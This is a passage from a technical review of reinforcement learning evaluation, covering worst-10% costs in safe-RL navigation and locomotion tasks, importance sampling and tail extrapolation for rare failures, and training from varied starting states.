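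| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

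The worst-10% costs are 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Only the CPO row has a mean cost within the budget, at 19, despite a tail cost of 139. The other eight rows exceed the budget on average too, so their mean costs alone would have shown that they were over budget. Later tests on another task, PointPush1, produced two more examples of low means with bad tails. SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 8 and a tail cost of 76, and OQ-SAC had a mean of 20 and a tail of 204.

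### Constraints that failed in navigation

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stronger kinds of constraint:

- a network that predicts violations, so that the policy pursues reward only where it expects none;
- an extra input that tells the policy how much of its budget is left, with a penalty once it has overspent;
- a Lagrangian multiplier that responds to the worst of the last ten training episodes, or to their mean and spread;
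- a critic that predicts 32 quantiles of future cost for each action and penalizes the highest ones.

The study covers 38 training runs, 29 on PointGoal1 and nine on PointButton1. Standard 100-episode results are reported for 17 PointGoal1 policies, including one trained without constraints, and none is tail-safe. As the penalties grew stronger, the return fell towards zero, but the worst-10% cost stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1 the tail cost stayed between 200 and 420. One explanation offered in the study is that the hazards lie where the robot has to go, so a penalty that discourages the danger also discourages the task. Each configuration was trained only once, so the individual results are less reliable than the common pattern.

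### Successes in locomotion

Controlling the tail was much easier in four locomotion tasks, where the cost is the number of steps in which a robot exceeds a speed limit. OQ-SAC uses a critic that predicts quantiles of cost, and its exploration favours actions that may have higher reward and lower cost than currently estimated. Each cell gives the mean return, then the worst-10% cost.

| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
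|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 / 0 | 3,255 / 597 | 3,146 / 581 |
| Hopper | 877 / 1.0 | 1,164 / 97 | 517 / 18 |
| Ant | 2,656 / 0.9 | 2,909 / 6.1 | 171 / 15 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 / 10.7 | 1,273 / 6.8 | 551 / 54 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every training run on three tasks and in four of five runs on Walker2d. The fifth Walker2d run had a tail cost of 28.3. SAC-Lagrangian was tail-safe in every run on Ant and Walker2d. PPO-Lagrangian had at least one unsafe run on every task, although two of its averages in the table are below 25.

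The successes didn't depend on OQ-SAC's special features. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, it remained tail-safe without the exploration method, and also when it penalized the mean predicted cost instead of the tail. Training an ordinary Lagrangian algorithm with a stricter budget was even simpler, and it also worked. With a training budget of 10 instead of 25, SAC-Lagrangian reduced the tail cost on HalfCheetah to zero, with a return of 1,693. With a budget of 5, both Lagrangian algorithms did the same on Hopper. These were single training runs, but they suggest that training for a lower mean cost can sometimes fix the tail.

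Tetteh and Fleming link the difference between the two kinds of task to how often an episode is both safe and productive. In further tests of 200 episodes, OQ-SAC stayed within the budget in all HalfCheetah episodes and 99.5% of Walker2d episodes, with typical returns above 2,900. On PointButton1, only 7% of episodes were both safe and high in return.

However, a policy can stay within the cost budget in most episodes and still have a high tail cost. In a version of PointGoal1 with two hazards, 94 of 100 episodes stayed within the budget, yet the worst-10% cost was 116, so the other six episodes must have averaged at least 177. That policy also earned almost no reward. The worst-10% cost was 41 with one hazard and 397 with sixteen, but each setting had only one training run.

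### How far these results reach

Every locomotion task had a tail-safe policy and no navigation task did, so Tetteh and Fleming can't tell whether the pattern of costs or some other difference between the tasks explains the result. They also note that most results come from three training runs, that each tail estimate rests on ten episodes, and that they set OQ-SAC's penalty separately for each task. The policies observed a few numbers instead of images, and there was only one cost to control.

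A hundred episodes are also too few to guarantee tail safety. If a HalfCheetah policy has no cost in any of them, up to 3% of its episodes could still have one. An episode's cost can reach 1,000, so the true worst-10% cost could be as high as 295. Without further assumptions, it would take 1,197 cost-free episodes to bring that limit below 25. The unsafe verdicts are more reliable, because the worst-10% cost can't be lower than the mean, and most of the navigation policies were over budget on average.

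The navigation layouts change at every reset, so the study is evidence about bad tails, not about training in one fixed layout. Tetteh and Fleming reset the simulator with the same 100 seeds for every policy, so different training runs on a task presumably faced the same 100 layouts. Averaging three runs better shows how the algorithm usually performs, but it doesn't triple the number of layouts tested.

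### What a usable report of returns contains

A usable report shows what the tester sampled, how much an unlucky sample could have changed the result, and what happened in the worst episodes. If the tester had drawn policy A's starting states at random, its report might contain the following.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Policy | Final version from one training run, with fixed parameters |
| Starts | 20 random draws from a stated distribution, one episode each, none discarded |
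| Chance during episodes | Random actions; deterministic simulator |
| Definition of failure | Return below 0, chosen before the test |
| Typical performance | Mean 85.65, median 100.5, IQR 4 |
| Failures | 1 of 20; 95% interval 0.1% to 25% |
| Bad tail | Worst-10% average −52, from two episodes that returned −200 and 96 |
| Records | Every return, with its starting state and random seed |

If the tester uses the same starting state for more than one episode, the report should give the number of distinct starting states as well as the number of episodes. A study of several training runs should report each run's tail separately, since an average over runs can hide one dangerous policy.

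The report should also explain how the tester chose the policy, because performance can rise and fall during training. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues, 2026) found that the usual choices, the final version or the best of those tested periodically, can fall well short of the best version reached in training. It recommends choosing the policy using separate validation episodes. The reported tail should then come from fresh episodes, because if a tester compares fifty saved versions on 20 episodes each, the winner may be a version whose failures didn't come up in those 20.

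## How can failures too rare for ordinary testing be found or forecast?

A tester can find rare failures sooner by running the policy mostly from the starts that look most dangerous. Reweighting the results gives an estimate of how often the policy would fail from normal starts. If the policy never fails in the test, the tester can still measure how close it came to failing and extrapolate to rarer starts. Guided search can require thousands of times fewer episodes than ordinary testing. But all these methods depend on clues from more common failures or near misses, and some failures give none.

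### Learning from a policy's earlier failures

Uesato and colleagues tried guided search on two simulated tasks, with five trained policies for each. A humanoid robot had to stand without falling, and a racing car had to get round a track without hitting a wall. After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, the median humanoid policy fell about once in 110,000 episodes. An ordinary test would need more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, so finding one failure could take longer than training did.

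The finished policy falls too rarely to reveal much about what causes its falls, but it fell far more often earlier in training, and the training records already contain the start and outcome of each episode. Uesato and colleagues used these records to train a second network that predicts f(s), the probability that an episode from start s ends in failure. It also receives the stage of training and the amount of random exploration, so its predictions can account for the finished policy's greater skill. Uesato and colleagues left out the earliest episodes, when the policy failed very often.

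The predictions can be far too high or too low and still be useful. If the network overestimates the danger of every starting state by a factor of ten, the most dangerous ones still rank highest.

To search for a fall, the tester draws 10,000 starts from the normal distribution, calculates f for each, and runs the policy only from the start with the highest value. If the robot stays up, the tester draws another 10,000 and tries again. The car search used batches of 1,000. Calculating f takes much less computation than simulating an episode, and drawing a new batch each time keeps the search from getting stuck on one bad prediction.

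The table shows the expected number of episodes until the first failure, given as the median of the five policies with the range in brackets.

| Task | Ordinary testing | Guided search | Median saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) | 5 (3 to 11) | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) | 33 (19 to 56) | 3,100 times |

For the humanoid, this cut the search from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. A simpler method, which replays the starts that caused falls during training, took a median of about 10,000 episodes. For one of the five humanoid policies, this method found no failures because the policy had learned to handle those starts.

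The humanoid's falls were probably avoidable, because Uesato and colleagues took its starting poses from episodes in which another trained policy had kept it upright. In the driving task, however, a "start" is the shape of the track, so the driving result concerns new track layouts, not perturbed starts on a fixed track.

### From dangerous starts to a failure rate

The search picks the worst of 10,000 starts for each episode, so a policy that falls once in 33 searched episodes doesn't have a failure rate of 3%. The Overcooked scores have the same limitation because the edits were also chosen. *Importance sampling* corrects for the choice of starts by weighting each result.

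Suppose 1% of starts are hard, and the policy fails from hard starts 10% of the time and never from the others. Its true failure rate is 0.001. An ordinary test of 1,000 episodes produces one failure on average, and there is a 37% chance that it produces none. If the tester instead draws 500 hard starts and 500 ordinary ones, about 50 episodes fail. Hard starts make up 50% of this test but only 1% of normal use, so each failure from one gets a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. The estimated failure rate is

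50 · 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.001

In general, let ρ(s) be the normal probability of start s and q(s) its probability in the test. If cₜ is 1 when episode t fails and 0 otherwise, the estimate from n episodes is

p̂ = (1/n) · Σₜ wₜcₜ, with wₜ = ρ(sₜ) / q(sₜ)

This estimate is correct on average for any q that gives some probability to every start from which the policy can fail. In the example, the standard error is about 0.00014, compared with 0.001 for the ordinary test. An ordinary test would need about 53,000 episodes to be equally precise.

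### The square-root rule

A good choice of q makes the estimate vary less from one test to the next. The variance depends on the sum

Σₛ ρ(s)² · f(s) / q(s)

Testing one start more often shrinks its term but leaves fewer tests for the other starts, which makes their terms grow. The sum is smallest when

q(s) is proportional to ρ(s) · √f(s)

If two starting states are equally common but one is 100 times as likely to cause a failure, that one should get ten times as many tests.

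Testing starts in proportion to f itself neglects the safer ones. Suppose the ordinary starts in the example do fail, once in 100,000 episodes. The square-root rule then gives almost exactly the half-and-half split used above. Testing in proportion to f would give hard starts 99% of the episodes, and a failure from an ordinary start would have a weight of about 100. One such failure in a test of 1,000 episodes would raise the estimated rate from 0.1% to about 10%.

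The tester can apply the rule without listing every start, by drawing starts from the usual distribution and keeping each with probability √f(s). A start with a predicted failure rate of 10% then has a 32% chance of being kept, and one with a predicted rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 0.3% chance. Uesato and colleagues also allow exponents other than one half. A larger exponent may work better if the predictions are too high, and a smaller one if they are too low.

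They then measured how many episodes each method needs to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time. For driving, importance sampling needed 750 episodes and ordinary testing 11,000. For the humanoid, they needed 15,000 and 510,000. These reductions, 14-fold and 34-fold, are much smaller than those for the search, because the search only has to find one way of failing, while an estimate of the rate has to account for all of them.

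Importance sampling also helps to choose between saved versions of a policy. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy from different points in training. In the ordinary test, 36 of them never fell, so it couldn't rank them. The weighted test identified the weaker ones and made the choice more than three times as reliable.

### When strong and weak policies fail differently

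The predictor learns from weaker policies, so it can help only if their failures are related to the final policy's failures. That is plausible for a humanoid that gradually gets better at keeping its balance, but less so if late training creates a new weakness, such as a behavior that works only along the usual route.

Suppose the predictor in this example misses a danger, and one in every 1,000 supposedly ordinary starts always ends in failure. The true failure rate is then about 0.002, twice what it was. But there is a 61% chance that the 500 ordinary starts in the test include none of these, which leaves the estimate at about 0.001. If they include one, that failure has a weight of 1.98 and raises the estimate to about 0.003. The estimate is correct on average over many tests, but most single tests give about half the true rate, with a misleadingly small error bar.

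Uesato and colleagues argue that their accurate estimates show good coverage of failures, since the estimates would have varied widely if the sampling had badly neglected some of them. They could check the accuracy because they had run 20 million ordinary episodes to find the humanoid's true failure rate. A tester who needs importance sampling usually can't run enough ordinary episodes to make this check.

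They suggest two partial safeguards. Their humanoid predictor raises its estimate for starts unlike any in its training data, so unfamiliar starts are more likely to be tested. A tester can also run an ordinary test alongside the weighted one and rely on the ordinary test if it produces several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

### Importance sampling since 2025

Uesato and colleagues' method gives an estimate but no confidence limit. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, add one. They draw a share α of the starts from a region that looks dangerous and the rest from the normal distribution. No weight can then exceed W = 1/(1 − α), which rules out the enormous weights that make other estimates unstable. With confidence 1 − β, the true failure rate is at most

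p̂ + √(2V · ln(2/β) / n) + 7W · ln(2/β) / (3(n − 1))

where V is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes. The method also doesn't need weaker policies. It explores the starts with a statistical model that looks for the boundary between safe and failing ones, then draws a shape around the failing region.

In a simulated braking task, the gap between the importance-sampling limit and the true failure rate shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n for ordinary counting. This is an advantage in very long tests, but the last term of the formula is large in short ones. With α = 0.5 and 1,000 episodes, the example above would typically give a 95% upper limit of 1.9%, while an ordinary test with one failure in 1,000 episodes gives 0.47%. Importance sampling may therefore give a much better estimate but a weaker guarantee. The two methods give about the same limit at 100,000 episodes,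 and importance sampling is slightly better at a million.

A pass-or-fail result also doesn't show whether the search is getting closer to a failure. In simulated robots, *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) measures how far each trial is from known failures, using the distance to the nearest kind if there are several. This guides the search, but only towards kinds of failure for which the tester already has examples.

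In the methods so far, the tester chooses only the starting state. A tester can also choose what happens during the episode, such as when something pushes the robot. Each choice then needs its own weight, and the episode's weight is the product of them all. If each weight lies between 0.5 and 2, the product of 20 can range from about one millionth to about one million. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) mentions this problem in the context of robots that face difficult terrain and outside forces.

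*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) estimates how often a language model's long chains of random choices lead to a rare event, by training a second model to produce that event more often. It tests the method on more than 300 kinds of event, some as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling with the same amount of computing. The approach looks promising for policies that choose their actions at random, but the experiments used only text.

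### Extrapolating from near misses

Importance sampling needs some failures to count, but extrapolation can work without any if the tester can score how close the policy came to failing.

For example, suppose a tester measures a policy's regret (its shortfall from the best possible return) from 1,000 random starts, and a regret above 65 counts as a failure. None of the starts reaches that level. One start in 10 has a regret of at least 30, one in 100 at least 40, and one in 1,000 at least 50. Each tenfold increase in rarity adds 10 points, so the highest regret among n starts should be about

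20 + 10 · log₁₀ n

For 100,000 starts this gives 70. The line crosses 65 at a frequency of one start in about 32,000, so the tester should expect about three failures in 100,000 episodes, even though they have seen none.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed this method to forecast the worst response a language model might give after release. Write S(τ) for the share of cases with a score above τ. They assume that in the upper tail

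log S(τ) ≈ aτ + b

and fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S(τ) to 1/n and solving for τ gives the forecast for n cases, −(log n + b)/a. The justification comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For many distributions, though not all, the far tail comes close to a straight line on this scale.

Their score for a question is −log(−log p), where p is the probability that the question produces a harmful answer. The score is about −2.6 when p is one in a million, −1.5 when p is 1% and 0.4 when p is 50%. A tester could score each starting state the same way, estimating its failure probability by running many episodes from it. That wouldn't work in a fully deterministic task, where each start either always fails or never does, but a graded score such as regret would still show near misses.

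Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest probability that any single question in a set of 10,000 to 90,000 would draw out instructions for making dangerous substances. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. This comparison shows why the fit should use only the tail, since underestimates are the more dangerous error.

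Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000 and assumed that questions in the test and after release came from the same distribution. Because each line is fitted to only ten scores, the forecast can vary a lot between test sets.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) instead forecasts the chance that at least one of n new questions has a risk above a chosen threshold. The calculation is the same as for repeated exposure to a catastrophe, except that the share of questions above the threshold replaces the catastrophe rate. That share is hard to estimate when the test contains few or no such questions.

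### Where the straight line goes wrong

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, spell out two assumptions behind the forecast. The tail has to stay straight as far as the forecast extends, and the test has to include the kinds of task that will produce the highest scores in use. They split the error for the highest score into

forecast − actual ≈ T + C − G

The rank term, T, is noise that arises because the ten highest scores in a test vary by chance. Its average isn't zero. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as roughly a one-in-1,000 event, but on a logarithmic scale it is usually rarer. This and the way the method fits the line make the line too steep, so the forecast tends to be too high. With ten scores and an extrapolation by a factor of 100, the average forecast equals the highest score expected from 4.6 times as many tasks. A tester can remove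 this average error by assigning slightly different rarities to the scores, but the noise remains.

C, the curvature term, comes from a tail that bends. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the one-in-100 score is 2.33 and the one-in-1,000 score is 3.09. A straight line through them gives 4.62 at one in 100,000, but the true value is 4.26. The error has the opposite sign when scores grow faster and faster with rarity. If the score doubles with each tenfold increase in rarity, from 10 at one in 100 to 20 at one in 1,000, the line gives 40 at one in 100,000, but the true value is 80.

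G, the occupancy term, appears when the test omits a rare, dangerous kind of task that occurs in use. It measures how far the worst of those tasks exceeds the worst of the common ones, so it always makes the forecast too low.

Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the method on real user prompts labeled as toxic in a chatbot's logs. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested. So although the forecasts in Jones and colleagues' study were mostly too high, that can't be relied on as a general safety margin.

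### A gridworld with rare traps

Schwarzer and Niekum then asked whether training could make a policy's worst failures easier to forecast. They used an 8×8 gridworld in which the policy has 10 moves to reach a goal at least five squares away. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal, −0.01 for each step and −1 for hitting a trap. Most layouts have no traps, but about 0.15% are full of them. The policy sees the whole layout, and its score on each layout is its expected regret. As in the driving task, both the layout and the start vary.

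Each test of 96 layouts was used to forecast the highest regret in another 1,920. The test has about an 86% chance of containing no trap layout, and the larger set has about a 95% chance of containing at least one, so the forecast for the original policy was usually far too low.

To reduce the forecast error, Schwarzer and Niekum made it part of the training objective. At each step they randomly split a set of layouts into a small test set and a large deployment set, fitted the forecast line to the small set, and adjusted the policy to reduce the line's error on the large one. A policy could also become predictable by getting worse on the easy layouts, so they blocked any adjustment that reduced the error by raising a regret score. They also rewarded a high average return.

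The table shows the results on new layouts, compared with the original policy. The last column shows each forecast after a simple correction fitted to the training layouts.

| Training | Squared forecast error | Average return | Worst regret | Squared forecast error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | 6 times smaller |
| Higher return only | 15 times smaller | 18% higher | 2.6 times smaller | 26 times smaller |
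| Forecast error included | 14 times smaller | 27% higher | 3.5 times smaller | 52 times smaller |

A 14-fold cut in squared error makes the typical error about 3.7 times smaller, but ordinary training for a higher return did just as well, with a 15-fold cut. The special objective clearly beat ordinary training only after the correction, and it also gave better returns.

In both cases, about 60 of the training layouts had traps. The policy became easier to forecast partly because it had trained on the rare danger. The method can help a developer who has a large collection of layouts and will later need many forecasts from small tests, but these results don't show that it prepares a policy for dangers missing from the collection.

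The main experiment calculated each regret exactly, which is impossible in most real tasks, so Schwarzer and Niekum repeated it with returns from sampled episodes. With 16 episodes per layout, the squared forecast error fell 30-fold and the average return rose from 0.76 to 0.91. With one episode per layout, the error still fell 6.5-fold, but the average return dropped to 0.16, which shows that a policy can become more predictable while getting much worse at its task. Many of the corrected forecasts in this version were also nearly identical regardless of the test results, so a small error after correction doesn't prove that the test was informative.

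### Why a missing kind of start stays hidden

The policy with a forecast regret of 70 among 100,000 starts was tested on 1,000 starts. If one start in 10,000 has an obstacle behind the robot, there is a 90% chance that such a test includes none of them. Suppose it included none, and that two policies behave identically from every start without such an obstacle. When there is an obstacle, one policy steps around it, and the other trips over it and has a regret of 200.

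Both policies produce the same 1,000 test scores, so any forecasting formula, from a straight line to a large neural network, must give the same forecast for both. A forecast of 70 may be good for the first policy, but it is far too low for the second because about ten of the 100,000 starts will have the obstacle. Running more episodes from the same 1,000 starts wouldn't help.

A forecaster could do better with information that the test scores don't contain, such as a designer's warning about obstacles or records from other robots. If the test does include one obstacle, the second policy's score of 200 will distort a line fitted to ten scores, so the forecast may swing from much too low to much too high.

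A test that resembles normal use can still miss rare failures. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two score distributions can be almost identical by common overall measures and still have arbitrarily different worst cases in a large enough deployment. Their proof adds very high scores that are rare enough to barely affect the overall comparison, but common enough that about two are likely to appear during the deployment.

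### Choosing between the methods

If a search finds one replayable failure from a valid start, that proves the policy can fail there, however the tester found it. Finding no failures proves much less, because the search may have missed them. Jones and colleagues add that a search can find failures too rare to matter in practice.

| Method | What the tester needs | What it can establish | Main weakness |
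|---|---|---|---|
| Guided search | A way to rank starts by danger | That a particular failure exists | Gives no failure rate |
| Importance sampling | The probability of each start in normal use and in the test | The failure rate, with a confidence limit if the weights are bounded | Unexpected failures can make a short test misleading |
| Extrapolation | A graded score and a tail that stays straight | A forecast of the worst score in a longer run | Can't reveal a kind of start missing from the test |

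*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) found that, on small language models, importance sampling estimated the probability of rare outputs better than extrapolation from the models' internal values, and both beat ordinary sampling. Jones and colleagues extrapolate differently, by fitting a line through the highest risk scores, so the comparison doesn't show how well their method works.

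Importance sampling seems the better choice when the tester has a fast simulator and knows how often each start occurs. Extrapolation has an advantage when failures are dangerous even during a test, because search and importance sampling both cause failures on purpose. Schwarzer and Niekum prefer it for that reason. A real humanoid robot, unlike a simulated one, might break on its first fall.

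## Does training from more varied starts remove the bad tail?

Training from more varied starts usually raises the average return from perturbed starts and can remove particular failures from the bad tail, but none of the main studies shows that it removes the whole tail. They report average scores or success rates, and where they count failures, the improved policies usually still fail in more than 10% of episodes.

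### When a better average means a better tail

Ordinary training maximizes the average return over the initial-state distribution. If a kind of start makes up 1% of training episodes, it gets 1% of the weight in that average, so a policy can score well while always failing from it. Suppose a policy earns a return of 50 from every start, and after retraining it earns 100 from nine starts in ten and 0 from the rest. The average rises from 50 to 90, but the average of the worst 10% falls from 50 to 0.

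Training can improve returns from some starts without lowering returns from others. On the thirteen-square board, beginning training episodes in every square would reveal the two bad arrows, and correcting them raises the worst-10% average from −17.7 to 5 without reducing the return from the usual start. This is harder with a neural network, because it uses the same parameters in every state and training time is limited.

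Several of the studies below score each episode as a success (1) or a failure (0). If the failure probability is p, the average of the worst share α of episodes is

CVaR_α = 1 − p/α when p is below α, and 0 otherwise

If a success returns 1 and a failure returns 0, a higher success rate raises the average return of the worst 10% of episodes only once the policy succeeds more than 90% of the time. Cutting the failure rate from 80% to 20% prevents most failures, but the worst 10% of episodes are all failures both before and after, so their average stays at 0. Cutting the failure rate from 5% to 1% raises that average from 0.5 to 0.9.

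### Starting a walker on the ground

The most direct way to add variety is to widen the initial-state distribution by hand. *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues, 2017) did this for simulated robots that the standard benchmarks start in nearly the same posture every time. Trained from the standard starts, a two-legged walker learned to walk well, but a small disturbance could make it fall, and it couldn't get up. A swimming robot couldn't turn back after a change of heading.

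Rajeswaran and colleagues then started some of the walker's training episodes with the robot lying face down, so it had to learn to stand up as well as walk. They gave the swimmer and a four-legged robot random headings. They also adjusted the rewards and the robots' masses and joint strengths, and removed the rule that ends an episode after a fall.

To separate the effects of some of these changes, they compared three kinds of training for the walker and a one-legged hopper. The first ended episodes at a fall, the second let them continue but kept the narrow starts, and the third used varied starts. They then pushed each robot for half a second and measured how far it travelled. For the swimmer, they changed the heading by up to 90 degrees instead. Varied starts gave the best results, even though no robot had experienced a push in training.

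This could plausibly shorten the tail, because a walker that falls now loses only the time it takes to stand up instead of the rest of the episode. But the study measured distance after selected disturbances, not how often a robot fails to recover. Varied starts also don't directly stop tiny differences from growing during normal walking, which Young and Pugeault's penalties were meant to do.

### Exploring before the task begins

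The agent's own actions can produce varied starts, so designers don't have to choose them. In Amidar, training with random opening actions almost doubled the reward from edited starts. Explore-Go (Weltevrede et al., 2024) replaces the random actions with a separate exploration policy that ignores the task's reward.

At the start of each training episode, the program draws a number k between 0 and a limit K and runs the exploration policy for k steps. The task policy then takes over from wherever the agent has ended up and learns only from what happens next. A later paper, *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024), notes that the method doesn't require knowing in advance which states are reachable.

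Weltevrede and colleagues use a cross-shaped gridworld to explain why this might help even from unreachable starts. The goal is in the centre, and each of four training tasks starts the agent on a different arm with a different background colour. Along the shortest paths, the colour alone reveals which way to move, so a policy can learn to rely on it. Extra moves connect the tips of the arms, so an exploring agent sees each colour on every arm, and the colour no longer predicts the right move.

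PPO trained with up to eight random moves before each episode learned more slowly than ordinary PPO but ended with similar scores on the training tasks. It did significantly better when the background had a new colour.

The results were weaker on Procgen, a collection of 16 video games with automatically generated levels. Weltevrede and colleagues trained on 200 levels of each game and tested on other levels. Explore-Go made no significant difference in 11 games, may have helped in three and may have hurt in two. In the three games where it may have helped, other objects move on their own, so the agent meets new situations even if it barely moves. Weltevrede and colleagues suspect that their exploration policy was too weak to find interesting starts in the other games.

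These experiments provide no evidence about the tail, because they report only average performance. New Procgen levels change the map as well as the start.

### Rewards for visiting varied states

Another approach rewards variety throughout the episode. Let d(s) be the share of its time that a policy spends in state s, with later steps counting less if the task discounts rewards. The *entropy* of this distribution,

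H(d) = −Σₛ d(s) · ln d(s)

is highest when the policy divides its time evenly among all states. *State-entropy regularization* maximizes the average reward plus α · H(d), where a larger α makes variety more valuable.

The more common *policy entropy* rewards the agent for choosing actions randomly, which tends to produce small deviations from a single route. State entropy encourages the agent to use several good routes, so it has alternatives if one is blocked.

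*State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* proves an exact guarantee for changes to the reward. Suppose an adversary can alter the rewards within a set whose size depends on α and a budget ε. With S states, the lowest average reward it can inflict on the policy is

average reward − α · (ln S − H(d)) − ε

The adversary does the most damage by lowering rewards where the policy spends most of its time. If the policy divides its time evenly among 10 of 100 states, ln S − H(d) is about 2.3. If it divides its time evenly among 50, this falls to about 0.7, so the adversary can do less harm. Maximizing the regularized objective is the same as maximizing this worst case.

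For changed dynamics there is only a lower bound, and it requires positive rewards r. If d̃(s) is the share of time spent in s after the change, then

new average reward ≥ exp(old average of ln r − α · (ln S − H(d)) − ε)

provided that

α · ln[(1/S) · Σₛ (d(s)/d̃(s))^(1/α)] ≤ ε

The bound follows from the change in how often the policy visits each state, so the same argument covers a perturbed start. But it gives no useful guarantee when the start ruins the episode. If a walker spends the whole episode on the floor, d̃(s) is close to zero for the states of its normal gait. The ratios then become very large, and the condition holds only for a very large ε, which makes the bound too loose.

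No entropy bonus can give the exact worst case for changed dynamics. If every state gives the same reward, changing the dynamics has no effect on the return, so the correction for the worst case must be zero. An entropy bonus doesn't depend on the reward, so it would have to be zero for all other rewards too.

The study proves that, for any positive α and any chosen amount, there is a task in which the best regularized policy's CVaR is worse than the best ordinary policy's by that amount. For example, suppose one route always returns 10, while another returns 20 nine times in ten and −81 otherwise, for an average of 9.9. If the riskier route passes through more varied states and earns an extra entropy bonus of 0.2, it scores higher on the regularized objective, although its worst-10% average is −81 instead of 10. The theorem does not show that such tasks are common.

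In the experiments, agents learned to cross an empty grid and then faced a large wall, scattered obstacles or a moved goal. State entropy helped most with the wall and the moved goal, while policy entropy did slightly better with scattered obstacles. State entropy also helped a simulated arm push a puck around a new wall. None of these tests moved the agent's start, and they measured success rates, not the tail of returns.

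The benefit also depended on how many episodes the algorithm used to estimate the entropy. With only a few, state entropy could do worse than policy entropy. If the algorithm estimates entropy from one episode at a time, the agent can earn a high bonus by always taking the same long route past as many states as possible, so it learns one detour instead of several alternative routes. Performance in the original environment hardly changed, so a tester would have to try perturbed environments to notice the problem.

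### Keeping several strategies alive

Fine-tuning can make a policy narrower even if it can already solve a task in several ways. Suppose a policy takes route A 60% of the time, an equally good route B 20% of the time and a dead end 20% of the time. Success returns 1 and failure returns 0, so the average return is 0.8 and the return from either good route is 0.2 above it.

In a simple policy-gradient algorithm, the expected increase in a route's raw score is proportional to its probability times this advantage. That gives 0.6 · 0.2 = 0.12 for A and 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.04 for B. Route A's score therefore rises three times as fast as B's, although the routes are equally good. Losing B does no harm from the usual start, but B may be the only route that works from another room.

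*Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* counteracts this by scoring several episodes together. For n episodes from the same state, the objective is

(average return of the n episodes) · (diversity of the n episodes)

with both factors scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In the gridworld experiments, n was 4, and diversity was the share of episodes that visited different sets of rooms, or zero if they all visited the same set. Counting each success as 1, four successes through the same rooms score 0. Four successes divided between two sets of rooms score 0.5. Three successes and one failure, all through different rooms, score 0.75.

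Every episode in a group receives the same training signal, so even a failed episode can become more likely if it adds variety. The algorithm, a modified PPO, also returns to states in the middle of earlier episodes and runs eight new episodes from each. Training from these additional starts may explain part of its advantage over standard PPO.

The researchers trained the policies first on expert demonstrations, then by trial and error on 50 fixed combinations of layout and task. For the perturbed test, they moved the agent to other rooms. Each cell shows the success rate from the usual start, then from the moved starts. REINFORCE is a simpler policy-gradient algorithm than PPO.

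| Task set | Before fine-tuning | REINFORCE | PPO | Polychromic PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goto | 34.2% / 30.2% | 73.0% / 41.3% | 46.2% / 21.1% | 80.2% / 60.6% |
| Pickup | 21.4% / 15.2% | 39.8% / 22.0% | 33.4% / 12.5% | 63.2% / 33.4% |
| Synthseq | 20.2% / 20.0% | 45.4% / 19.3% | 32.2% / 16.6% | 47.0% / 30.6% |
| Bosslevel | 20.6% / 23.8% | 33.4% / 22.5% | 38.8% / 26.6% | 45.2% / 34.3% |
| Four Rooms | 70.4% / 65.0% | 89.6% / 82.7% | 89.2% / 15.3% | 92.4% / 88.7% |

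In Goto, where the agent must go to a named object, standard PPO improved success from the usual start but made the policy worse from other rooms. The damage was greatest in Four Rooms, where success from moved starts fell from 65.0% to 15.3% with PPO but rose to 82.7% with REINFORCE. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore doesn't always make a policy this much worse from other starts.

The polychromic policies had the highest success rate from moved starts in every row. They reduced the failure probability, but even in Four Rooms they failed in 11.3% of episodes. The worst 10% of episodes were therefore all failures, as they were before fine-tuning.

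The study also gave policies up to 160 attempts at each task and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. Polychromic policies did well on this measure too, but it depends only on the best attempt at each task. A policy that succeeds 1% of the time has an 80% chance of at least one success in 160 independent attempts. A test of the bad tail would instead measure how often at least one attempt fails.

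### Moving the objects farther in stages

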